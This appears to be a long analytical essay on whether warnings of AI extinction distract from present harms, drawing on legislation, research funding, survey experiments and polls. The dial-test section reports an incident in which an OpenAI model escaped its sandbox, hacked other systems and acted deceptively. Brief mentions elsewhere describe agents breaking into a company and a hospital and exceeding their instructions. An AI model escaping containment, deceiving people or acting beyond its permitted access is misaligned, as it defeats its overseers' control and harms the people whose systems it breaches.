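Marcus does think AI can do harm. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports that he signed that year's pause letter, though not the extinction statement two months later. In October 2026 he warned that AI would cause deaths and that leaving companies to police themselves was not enough, as Moriarty reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026). He also thinks that many people at the AI companies sincerely fear extinction. Ball is more suspicious, and the summary above *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) calls extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". The distraction claim doesn't depend on which of them is right, because a warning could enrich a company just as much whether or not it was sincere.

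### Hype and investment

Investment in generative AI did rise. Swoboda and colleagues cite a figure of $25.2 billion for 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 total, but they doubt that talk of extinction had much to do with it. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, months before either of the famous open letters, and they think its release explains both the investment and the alarm. Yearly totals can't rule out that the letters added to investment, but Marcus gives no figures for the billions he says each warning brings in.

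It isn't clear whether a warning that a product might end the world should attract investors or deter them. They learn that its makers think it is very powerful, but also that governments may soon restrict it.

AI Now's own account of the history suggests that AI can be hyped without talk of extinction. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, an ambitious AI programme now well known for its failure. Its supporters hoped for new weapons and commercial opportunities, and they worried about competition from Japan. The same motives, with China in place of Japan, would also explain much of today's spending.

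OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement, which AI Now quotes, is better evidence for the critics. In it, OpenAI wrote that it was hard to grasp how much good human-level AI might do, or how much harm if people built or used it badly. Fear of AI was apparently part of the case for starting the company that later set off the boom. If so, the people who worried about AI may well have sped up its development, though by founding a laboratory rather than by frightening investors into giving money.

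Swoboda and colleagues argue that more investment need not lead to neglect, because the extra money could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. But companies don't have to spend it that way, and a richer company will usually put more products in front of more people, which would increase present harms even if they got as much attention as before. Marcus's complaint is largely of this kind. It is a serious charge against the people who warn of extinction, but it differs from the charge of distraction, so evidence about where attention goes won't settle it.

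### Executives and other experts

Technology executives are prominent in debates about AI policy, and several of them signed the extinction statement. Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and campaigners signed it too. They also compare AI with tobacco and energy, where executives had great influence over policy and typically used it to play down the risks. Wealth and lobbying explain that influence without any need for talk of extinction. Executives who argue for self-regulation may well draw attention away from the harm their products do, but they would have reason to argue for it even if nobody talked about extinction.

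AI Now's version of the worry is harder to dismiss because it concerns technical people in general. If AGI is about to transform medicine, schools and work, people who understand AI start to look like experts on all three, while nurses, teachers and other workers are seen only as people the change will affect.

A review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), of the University of Fribourg and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, gives this claim some support. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that computer scientists and engineers had written most of them. Almost none discussed the chips, electricity, investment or politics on which any future AI would depend. That is a weakness in the literature. But the review covered only papers about existential risk, so it can't show whether computer scientists and engineers displace others when a government wants advice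 about hospitals.

In American state AI committees, optimism about ordinary uses of AI seems to have done more than fear of extinction to keep present harms off the agenda. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined the work of these committees, which mostly discussed AI one sector at a time. For government services, 83% covered the benefits of AI and only 58% covered the risks. The benefits included chatbots to help people use public services, help with drafting legislation, and better medical diagnosis, none of which requires AGI.

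### What companies and newspapers talk about

Swoboda and colleagues see little sign that companies steer discussion towards future risks. They note that in February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company's contracts discouraged employees from taking safety concerns to regulators. A company that wanted everyone to talk about catastrophe would be unlikely to do that. But these are two examples, one of them an allegation, and a company can apologise for its pictures and still talk about superintelligence.

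A broader study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), found a different bias. It reports that when AI companies disclose risks, they concentrate almost entirely on malicious use and say little about damage from ordinary, profitable use, such as chatbots that companies design to keep people talking. If those disclosures distract the public, they do so by drawing attention to criminals, who are a present danger. Talk of misuse can therefore also distract, and it helps companies by putting the blame on someone else.

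*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 16,312 news articles about AI's negative effects, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in 27 countries. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of the articles, societal risks such as job losses and political deception in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks such as bias and breaches of privacy in 32.9%. Right-leaning outlets wrote about existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%).

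These numbers are rough. A language model sorted the articles, and it plainly misclassified about 15% of the 1,060 items that the researchers had classified by hand. Paywalls also excluded many articles. Errors of that size could change the 7% figure considerably, but they could not bring it near 50%.

The wording of the categories matters more. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covered six countries over the same period but used different categories, one of which included every kind of safety failure and limitation. That category appeared in 20% of American articles, well behind social, economic and environmental harms at 37.3%. Extinction did not dominate the news in either study, even though both covered the months of the two open letters. However, neither study covers 2026 or measured how prominent the articles were, and a front-page story about extinction may draw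 more attention than ten about bias on the business pages.

### The assumption that attention is a fixed sum

All four effects depend on the assumption that the amount of attention people give to AI is fixed, so any attention extinction gains must be taken from present harms. People seldom state this assumption, but Bareis and colleagues do. They argue that politicians and the public have limited attention, and that spending resources on one possible future inevitably takes them from another or from a present problem.

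Talk of extinction draws attention from present harms only if people would otherwise give those harms more attention. An hour spent reading about superintelligence does take time from something else, but that could be watching football rather than reading about biased software or faulty chatbots.

| | Total attention to AI risk | Extinction | Present harms | Share for present harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
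| No talk of extinction | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| The total is fixed | 100 | 20 | 80 | 80% |
| Alarm raises the total | 150 | 40 | 110 | 73% |
| Alarm makes people switch off | 80 | 20 | 60 | 75% |

If total attention is fixed at 100 units, the 20 that go to extinction leave 80 for present harms. If alarm brings in new readers, voters and politicians and raises the total to 150, 40 can go to extinction and present harms still get 110, more than the 100 they started with. With 40 going to extinction, present harms break even when the total is 140. In the bottom row, people despair or get bored, and present harms lose more attention than they would under a fixed total.

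Present harms get the most attention in the row where their share is lowest. We therefore can't use percentages like those from the news studies to determine whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. The percentages show that extinction has not come to dominate the discussion, but not what the discussion would have been like without it.

Rising totals don't settle the matter either, because attention to present harms can grow even while talk of extinction holds it back. Suppose two similar states each pass ten laws on present harms in a year. The next year, the state with widespread talk of extinction passes 14, and the state with hardly any passes 16. Without that talk, the first state might have passed two more. Good evidence would come from comparisons like this one, or from checking whether coverage of present harms drops below its usual level after a burst of stories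 about extinction. Even then, the release of a new model could have caused both the burst and the drop.

Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on evidence that concern about present harms has held steady or grown, such as search trends and the continued funding of AI ethics organisations. This leaves a gap in their case, because such evidence counts against a large loss of attention but can't exclude a modest one. They also concede that some trade-offs are real. For instance, someone worried about bias may want a developer to clean up its training data, while someone worried about an AI takeover may think this would achieve nothing.

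The answer probably also depends on whose attention is at stake. Survey experiments, described in the next section, provide evidence against the idea that individual readers have a fixed amount of attention to divide between these risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that result but considers the question still open for institutional agendas, funding, and regulators' attention. A legislative committee, for example, can hold only a limited number of hearings in a session, however concerned its members are.

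### SB 1047 and the laws around it

California's 2024 legislative session was a practical test of the fixed-sum assumption about attention. The legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models that the Center for AI Safety helped draft. It would have required safety testing, set up an oversight board and made companies legally liable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Around the same time, he signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content.

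Swoboda and colleagues take this as evidence against the fourth effect. Newsom had both kinds of bill on his desk, and the ones about present harms became law while he vetoed SB 1047, which was about catastrophe. He said that SB 1047 could burden the state's AI companies and hold back innovation. He also objected that it overlooked smaller, specialised models, which might prove just as disruptive or more so. That second objection is close to what critics of extinction talk say, and it helped to defeat the bill. If the veto involved any distraction, concern about present harms drew attention from catastrophe.

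Bareis and colleagues read the same bill very differently, as evidence that talk of existential risk had already begun to shape American policy. People saw SB 1047 as a prototype for national legislation, and it dealt with harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". They report that, according to critics, such proposals steered the American debate towards speculative threats and still do. They see the same influence in Europe, where Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, and Yoshua Bengio later chaired a working group on the code of practice for general-purpose AI.

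The two readings are compatible up to a point, because a bill can dominate a debate and then fail. The Karlsruhe reading is right that a veto can't recover the months that legislators, lobbyists and journalists spent on SB 1047. But to show distraction, one would want a bill on present harms that died because of SB 1047, and Bareis and colleagues don't name one. They are less convincing when they write that ties between Vice President JD Vance and investors such as Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. The administration in which Vance serves has spent much of its effort on AI trying to stop states from regulating it.

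After the veto, concern about extinction neither dominated state AI legislation nor disappeared from it. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 144 state AI laws enacted that year, up from 99 in 2024, and 67 of the 144 dealt with deepfakes. California and New York also passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to prepare and share safety reports, which were among the year's most publicised measures. Illinois has since joined them, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The three states' laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so they partly address things that have already gone wrong.

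In 2026 chatbots replaced deepfakes as the main subject of state AI bills. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that legislators introduced close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states and passed at least a dozen, far more than in any other category. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) found that states were moving from broad AI laws towards separate bills for particular harms, in areas such as health care and employment. California's legislature also passed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would forbid employers to rely solely on software when they discipline or fire someone. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that no other state had such a ban. In mid-September Governor Newsom had not yet decided whether to sign the act.

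These numbers suggest that state politicians have not forgotten about present harms, although counting laws is a crude way to measure attention. One law on advanced models may take more work than ten on deepfakes, and the count leaves out enforcement.

The state laws also complicate the claim that companies use talk of extinction to avoid regulation. The Illinois law requires outside audits of developers from 2028. OpenAI had opposed similar bills, but Engine reports that it endorsed this one, on the theory that a few large states can set a standard for the whole country. A company may prefer a single standard to fifty different laws, and its support doesn't prove that the law is strong, but endorsing required outside audits is very different from asking for self-regulation.

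When laws on present harms met organised resistance, it came mainly from Washington. In 2025 a group of Republican senators proposed a moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected. That December President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state laws that were not "minimally burdensome", and told the Commerce Department to look into withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026) suggests this pressure may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws without much reducing the number of laws passed. Twenty-nine states had passed at least one by the middle of the year.

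AI Now argues that US administrations of both parties have held back from regulating because they want American companies to win the race to AGI. If that is right, belief in AGI does weaken the protection people get from today's systems. But the harmful belief would be that AGI is worth racing to build, and people can believe that without thinking it might kill anyone. Warnings of extinction could strengthen the urge to race, as AI Now suspects, or they could give governments a reason to stop racing, which is what the pause letter asked for.

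The European Union's AI Act covers both present uses, such as software that sorts job applications, and the most capable general-purpose models. In the spring of 2026 negotiators reached political agreement to "modify and simplify" parts of it before most of its provisions took effect in August, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). Lawmakers usually simplify a law to make compliance easier for businesses, so in Europe too, any loss of protection has at least one possible explanation other than talk of extinction.

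### Research and money

Funding would be a good test of the distraction claim if anyone had good figures. Marcus guesses that the people he calls Doomers have raised "perhaps close to (if not over) a billion dollars by now." He doesn't say which years or organisations this covers, and there seems to be no comparable total for research on present harms. A billion dollars is a lot for a research field, but about 4% of what investors put into generative AI in 2023 alone.

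Even exact funding totals would leave two problems. First, much of the work addresses both present harms and future risks. A team that tests whether a model will help hackers is dealing with a present harm and perhaps a future catastrophe. Second, the totals wouldn't show where the money would otherwise have gone. A donor who fears extinction might have paid for pandemic prevention instead, in which case research on biased software lost nothing. A university department that replaces a specialist in discrimination with a specialist in superintelligence is a much clearer case of distraction.

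Published research partly makes up for the missing figures. Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability that five large AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly worked on alignment and on testing models before release, while their work on bias declined until only academics still studied it. This is the shift one would expect if talk of extinction draws attention from present harms.

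But "alignment" in this study includes the training that makes a chatbot follow instructions and give answers people like. Companies need that training to sell the product, whether or not they worry about extinction. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company has little to gain by publishing evidence that its chatbot is addictive or gives bad medical advice. Universities have less reason to protect those products, yet only 6% of their papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses, compared with 4% of the companies' papers.

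The universities' poor showing is partly because they can't see what happens when people use the products, since the companies hold the conversation logs and incident reports. Strauss and colleagues want outside researchers to have access to such data, with some legal protection for companies that share it. Talking less about extinction would not give researchers this access, which would help both those who study bad medical advice and those who want to know how often agents exceed their instructions.

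## Experiments that show people different accounts of AI risk

If people can only worry so much about AI, reading about extinction should make them worry less about biased software and lost jobs. Researchers can test this with a survey experiment, in which they randomly assign volunteers to read different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else. If their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the reading probably caused the difference.

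### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total. One group saw five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group saw five about harms AI does now, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same for all three topics.

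Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June. All were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice. The researchers also registered their 69 hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to fit hypotheses to the results afterwards.

Participants rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study they rated AI's capability, meaning how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given problem. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In the third study they asked about capability, likelihood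 and impact.

They report the effect of the headlines as regression coefficients, each roughly the average rating among people who saw the extinction headlines minus the average among people who saw none. The extinction headlines modestly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. An increase of 0.28 is what you would get if 28 of every 100 readers moved up one point and the rest didn't move.

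The distraction claim is about the other ratings, the ones for immediate harms. If extinction headlines distract people, these should fall.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
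| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. But with 69 hypotheses, three or four would pass that test by luck even if no headline ever changed anyone's mind, so the adjusted P values apply a stricter standard that allows for the number of tests. (A value of 0.00 is a very small number that has been rounded.)

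Six of the seven effects are increases, although only the first is clearly more than noise after the adjustment. This suggests that a frightening story about one danger from AI can make people slightly more willing to believe in others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people had a fixed amount of worry to divide among them.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, the largest number in the table, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. Contrast may explain it. People who have just read about the end of humanity may expect a biased hiring program to do less damage than they had thought, while still wanting it fixed. But in the third study, which had more participants, the same rating rose by 0.11, a change that could easily be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had found no consistent evidence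 of distraction, which is a fair summary and more cautious than their title.

Participants also rated immediate harms well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had seen. They rated the two about equally for impact.

### How much distraction the experiments could have missed

The third study found no clear effect on the perceived impact of immediate harms, but it does not show that there is none. Its estimate, a rise of 0.11 with a P value of 0.45, implies a margin of error of about 0.29 either way, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.40. That range excludes a fall as large as the one in the second study. A fall of 0.18 would still be worth knowing about, because it is more than half the size of the 0.31 rise in existential capability that the extinction headlines produced on the same ten-point scale.

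A deeper problem is that the ratings do not require participants to choose between risks. A participant can give extinction, bias and fraud ten out of ten each, but has limited time and attention for them. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the studies, including rankings of risks and support for a petition, but they base their conclusion about distraction on the ratings.

The experiments also measured only the immediate effect of a few minutes' reading on people paid to answer surveys. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for political ideology and gender, but that doesn't make the samples representative of either country. Years of alarming headlines might have a larger effect than reading five headlines, or people might get used to them.

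The distraction claim is largely about decisions such as how to divide a research budget, which bills a committee should hear, or what to put on a front page, and none of the participants was making those decisions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* sets the Zurich result beside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Both could be true, since the Zurich result is about readers and the argument is about institutions. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes put the finding modestly, saying that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

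The fieldwork is also old. In early 2024, no AI model had broken into a real company during a test, and headlines about extinction could cite only forecasts and expert opinion. If the danger now seems more real, such headlines might distract people from other worries more than they did then, or they might make people more worried about everything AI does. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the experiments or published a comparable one run since that autumn's events.

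Messages other than talk of extinction might also make people less wary of AI. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave some of 2,142 Americans positive messages about what AI could do for the environment. Those messages made people more optimistic, less keen on regulation and more willing to have the government subsidise AI. The experiment concerned only the environment, but the positive messages had the kind of effect that critics attribute to talk of extinction.

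### Which messages people say would move them

Campaigners also want to know which messages get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

The researchers used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the message most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one least likely to. Those two choices settle the order of five of the six possible pairs of messages. Each message appeared about 3,500 times over the whole survey. Unlike in the Zurich experiments, respondents could not rate every message highly.

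Messages about jobs were the most persuasive, and those about children did nearly as well. The messages about children also had the most consistent results, so their wording hardly mattered. Messages about weapons of mass destruction were modestly persuasive, most of all among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Respondents were more likely to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest of all. It ranked last or second-last in most groups, and its highest rank was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

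Messages about weapons did relatively well, even though weapons could also kill enormous numbers of people. People may therefore be rejecting extinction messages because they are hard to picture, rather than because the harm is so large. People have seen photographs of Hiroshima but have seen AI takeovers only in fiction. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people also avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with things that have no connection to their own lives. They acknowledge that they inferred these reasons from research in other fields and did not test them on AI messages.

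Maximum difference scaling ranks themes against each other, so one must come last even if it is nearly as effective as the rest. Suppose a message about jobs would get 10% of people to sign a petition and one about extinction would get 8%. If everyone could tell which moved them more, extinction would still finish last. The rankings also rely on respondents' own predictions of what would make them act. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The top-ranked theme may therefore be better at worrying people than at getting them to write to Congress.

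Warnings about jobs do not always worry people either. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which participants read that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Professor Anil Menon called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". If he is right, the debate over when powerful AI will arrive may matter less to the public than to its participants.

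Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, have a stake in the results because they want to mobilise the public behind regulation. They consider extinction a real risk, so they had no motive to play it down. But they also wanted to persuade other campaigners to talk about everyday harms, and they wrote the messages themselves. They kept the 18 messages similar in length, which removes one possible source of bias, but three messages are a small sample of what could be written about extinction. A single badly received line about a chatbot therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

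Their plan is almost the reverse of the claim that worrying about AGI distracts from present harms. They hope that anger about present harms, such as teenage suicides linked to chatbots, will lead to testing before release, outside audits and legal liability, which would also help protect against catastrophe. They admit that it might lead only to age limits and parental controls. People who work on present harms for their own sake may not like having their work used as a step toward someone else's goal, but the two groups would be asking for many of the same laws.

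The message test does not contradict the Zurich experiments. A leaflet about extinction can leave readers as worried about biased software as before and still fail to get their signatures. Such a leaflet does not harm campaigns about bias, but it does little for its own campaign. Its weakness matters for regulation if the campaigners would otherwise have printed a leaflet about jobs, which would have worked better.

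Believing in a danger also does not ensure that people give it priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a mid-2026 poll of American voters. In that poll, 27% thought AI likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

### Warnings from executives and a real incident

By the summer of 2026, campaigners had more concrete material for their messages. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held separately for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial to record their reactions from moment to moment.

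The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to be concerned about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks, which had seemed like fearmongering in July, now seemed plausible.

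This would help explain why existential risk did so badly in October 2025, when campaigners had few real incidents to describe. But the evidence is weak, because Engagious did not report how many people took part or assign them at random to the two scripts. The second script also differed in other ways that might have helped. It admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users had not believed about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising.

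One of its July findings was that participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. This suggests that campaigners may not need to win the argument over extinction. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" in general but were more open to these measures.

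### An hour on extinction at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured an audience's views before and after an event of about an hour, which left room for more argument than a headline does. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and about 13 more minutes went to the audience.

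About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered anonymous surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 chose the same band both times. The median answer moved up one band, from 40–60% to 60–80%, but the size of that shift mostly reflects the bands' 20-point width.

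The audience was not typical of the public, presumably because people who choose to attend a talk on extinction risk are already open to the idea. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

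The effect depended heavily on what people already knew.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Perhaps the better-informed had already heard the arguments and adjusted their estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may also have found some of the counterarguments more persuasive, such as the idea that language models learn human values from human writing. But the 20% in the bottom row represents two people, far too few to support a theory.

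The study had no control group, so nobody knows whether an equally good speaker on the other side would have moved the newcomers just as far in the opposite direction. Some people may also have given the answer they thought was expected, and the two men who ran the study were also the ones on stage. These problems don't mean the shift wasn't real, but they make it hard to say how much of it came from the strength of the arguments.

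The survey had no questions about present harms, so it cannot show whether an hour on extinction left people less concerned about fraud or bias. Such questions would have been easy to add, and would have tested the distraction claim with far more exposure than five headlines.

### Human-like language and who gets the blame

Critics of extinction talk often object to its vocabulary. Saying that a model "thinks", "wants" or "decides" makes it sound like something that could turn on its makers, and like something people could blame in their place. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such words change what readers believe.

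Between January and May 2026, Hou and colleagues gave Americans on Prolific seven or eight pages of articles to read, either about language models or about the recommendation systems that choose films and products for people. Half the participants in each group read a version that described the systems in human-like terms, and half read the same content without those terms. One version referred to how models "think and make the decisions they do", for example, and the other to "the mechanisms behind them". Everyone answered questions before and after reading. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a reading test, which left 815 people, including 97 who had instead read a "Doomsday" packet of unedited articles about catastrophic risks.

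Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike a P value, a Bayes factor can provide evidence of no effect. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect of human-like language on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. A single exposure therefore does very little, though an effect could still build up over years of reading such language.

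Participants who read the Doomsday packet came to see AI's effect on society as less positive (the Bayes factor was about 147,000, meaning the data fitted a change that many times better than no change). They also lost some confidence that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor of 37). The first result is more reliable because participants answered the same question before and after reading. The questions about safety testing were different before and after, and everyone got them in the same order, so some of that change may have come from the questions.

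The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed people's views about humans losing control of AI, which one would expect to be its main subject. This may be because the sample was only 97 people. Views about AI replacing human workers also changed little. Insofar as job loss is a present harm, that is a small piece of evidence against the claim that worrying about AGI distracts people from present harms.

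Hou and colleagues also asked who was to blame when AI did damage. Their results bear on a fear that Gebru, Bender and their co-authors expressed in 2023, that talk of uncontrollable digital minds would excuse the companies that build them. Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system itself by responsibility for mishaps ranging from minor to more serious, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. Neither human-like language nor the Doomsday packet noticeably shifted blame away from developers, though for the packet the data favoured no change by only about three to one. People might still assign blame differently after an agent had broken into a hospital on its own initiative, and judges and legislators might not share the views of people on Prolific.

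### Opinions and what people do

All of these studies measured what people said, which can be quite different from what they do. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* describes an experiment in which 482 of 993 respondents read that AI might erode children's mathematical skills. Before reading this, they thought AI was good for those skills. Afterwards, they thought on average that unrestricted use did long-term damage. Yet their demand for AI tools hardly changed, while their support for restrictions that would apply to everyone increased.

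A parent may think that AI tools are bad for children, but that it would be worse for one child to go without them while classmates get ahead. That parent has good reason to keep paying for the tools and to vote for a ban, so doing both need not be hypocritical. Support for rules may therefore be a better sign of concern about AI than personal behaviour, although a campaign for a consumer boycott of AI would not persuade these parents.

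*Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance* compared three scenarios among Chinese internet users. It found that the risk of losing their own property reduced their acceptance of generative AI the most, followed by loss of social welfare, while conflicts over technical ethics had the least effect. This fits the American message test, where the themes closest to people's own lives also did best, though accepting a product is different from campaigning about it.

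Researchers can measure something closer to political action than answers on a rating scale. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and jobs, and recorded both their opinions and whether they signed petitions on Change.org. Signing a petition takes only a minute, but it is a public action. To test the distraction claim well, researchers could show some people extinction stories and others none, wait a few weeks, and then offer everyone several petitions at once, including some about present harms, with time to sign only one.

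## What polls find the public fears

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, is the poll most relevant to this dispute. It found that 73% of American adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not. Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% had no opinion. The poll had 1,202 respondents, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026), so the 19-point gap is far too large to be due to chance in sampling.

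People can quote the 73% as evidence that the public fears extinction, or the 52% as evidence that it fears misuse. The two results are consistent, because someone who worries more about one danger can still worry about the other. Only 33% of adults chose agents, so at least 40% were concerned about human survival without choosing agents. At least 25% must have been concerned about survival and also chosen misuse, since 73 and 52 add up to 125.

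Of the 85% who chose one of the two dangers, 61% chose misuse. The remaining 39% chose the other, a large share for a danger that critics often dismiss as science fiction.

The poll compared misuse of AI with runaway agents, and both options mentioned harm to humanity. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus would choose misuse and might well have extinction in mind. Respondents couldn't choose biased software, lost jobs or bad medical advice. The result therefore shows that Americans worry more about misuse than about runaway agents, but it can't show that they put present harms ahead of existential risk.

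### Privacy, children and jobs

Other polls cover everyday harms. For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), University of Pennsylvania researchers asked what effect AI would have on various parts of American life over the next ten years. They asked 1,320 adults about six of these areas in June and July, and mostly the same people about others in February and March.

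| Area | Expect a negative effect | Expect a positive effect | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 69% | 6% | June–July |
| Children's safety online | 61% | 11% | June–July |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 12% | June–July |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 51% | 12% | June–July |
| Mental health and well-being | 48% | 17% | February–March |
| Medical research and discoveries | 16% | 57% | February–March |

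People are most negative about AI's effect on privacy, although privacy gets much less space in arguments about AI than extinction or jobs. A Fox News poll in April produced a similar order. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reported that 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped, while 56% thought it hurt American job creation and 21% thought it helped.

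People are gloomier about the country than about themselves. In February, Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) found that 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, but only 31% expected it to be bad for them personally. The same pattern appears with jobs. Although 58% in the Annenberg survey expected AI to be bad for employment, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 41% of people with a job were worried about losing it or having their hours cut. (That is 29% of all adults, since many of them don't work, and either figure could make a headline.)

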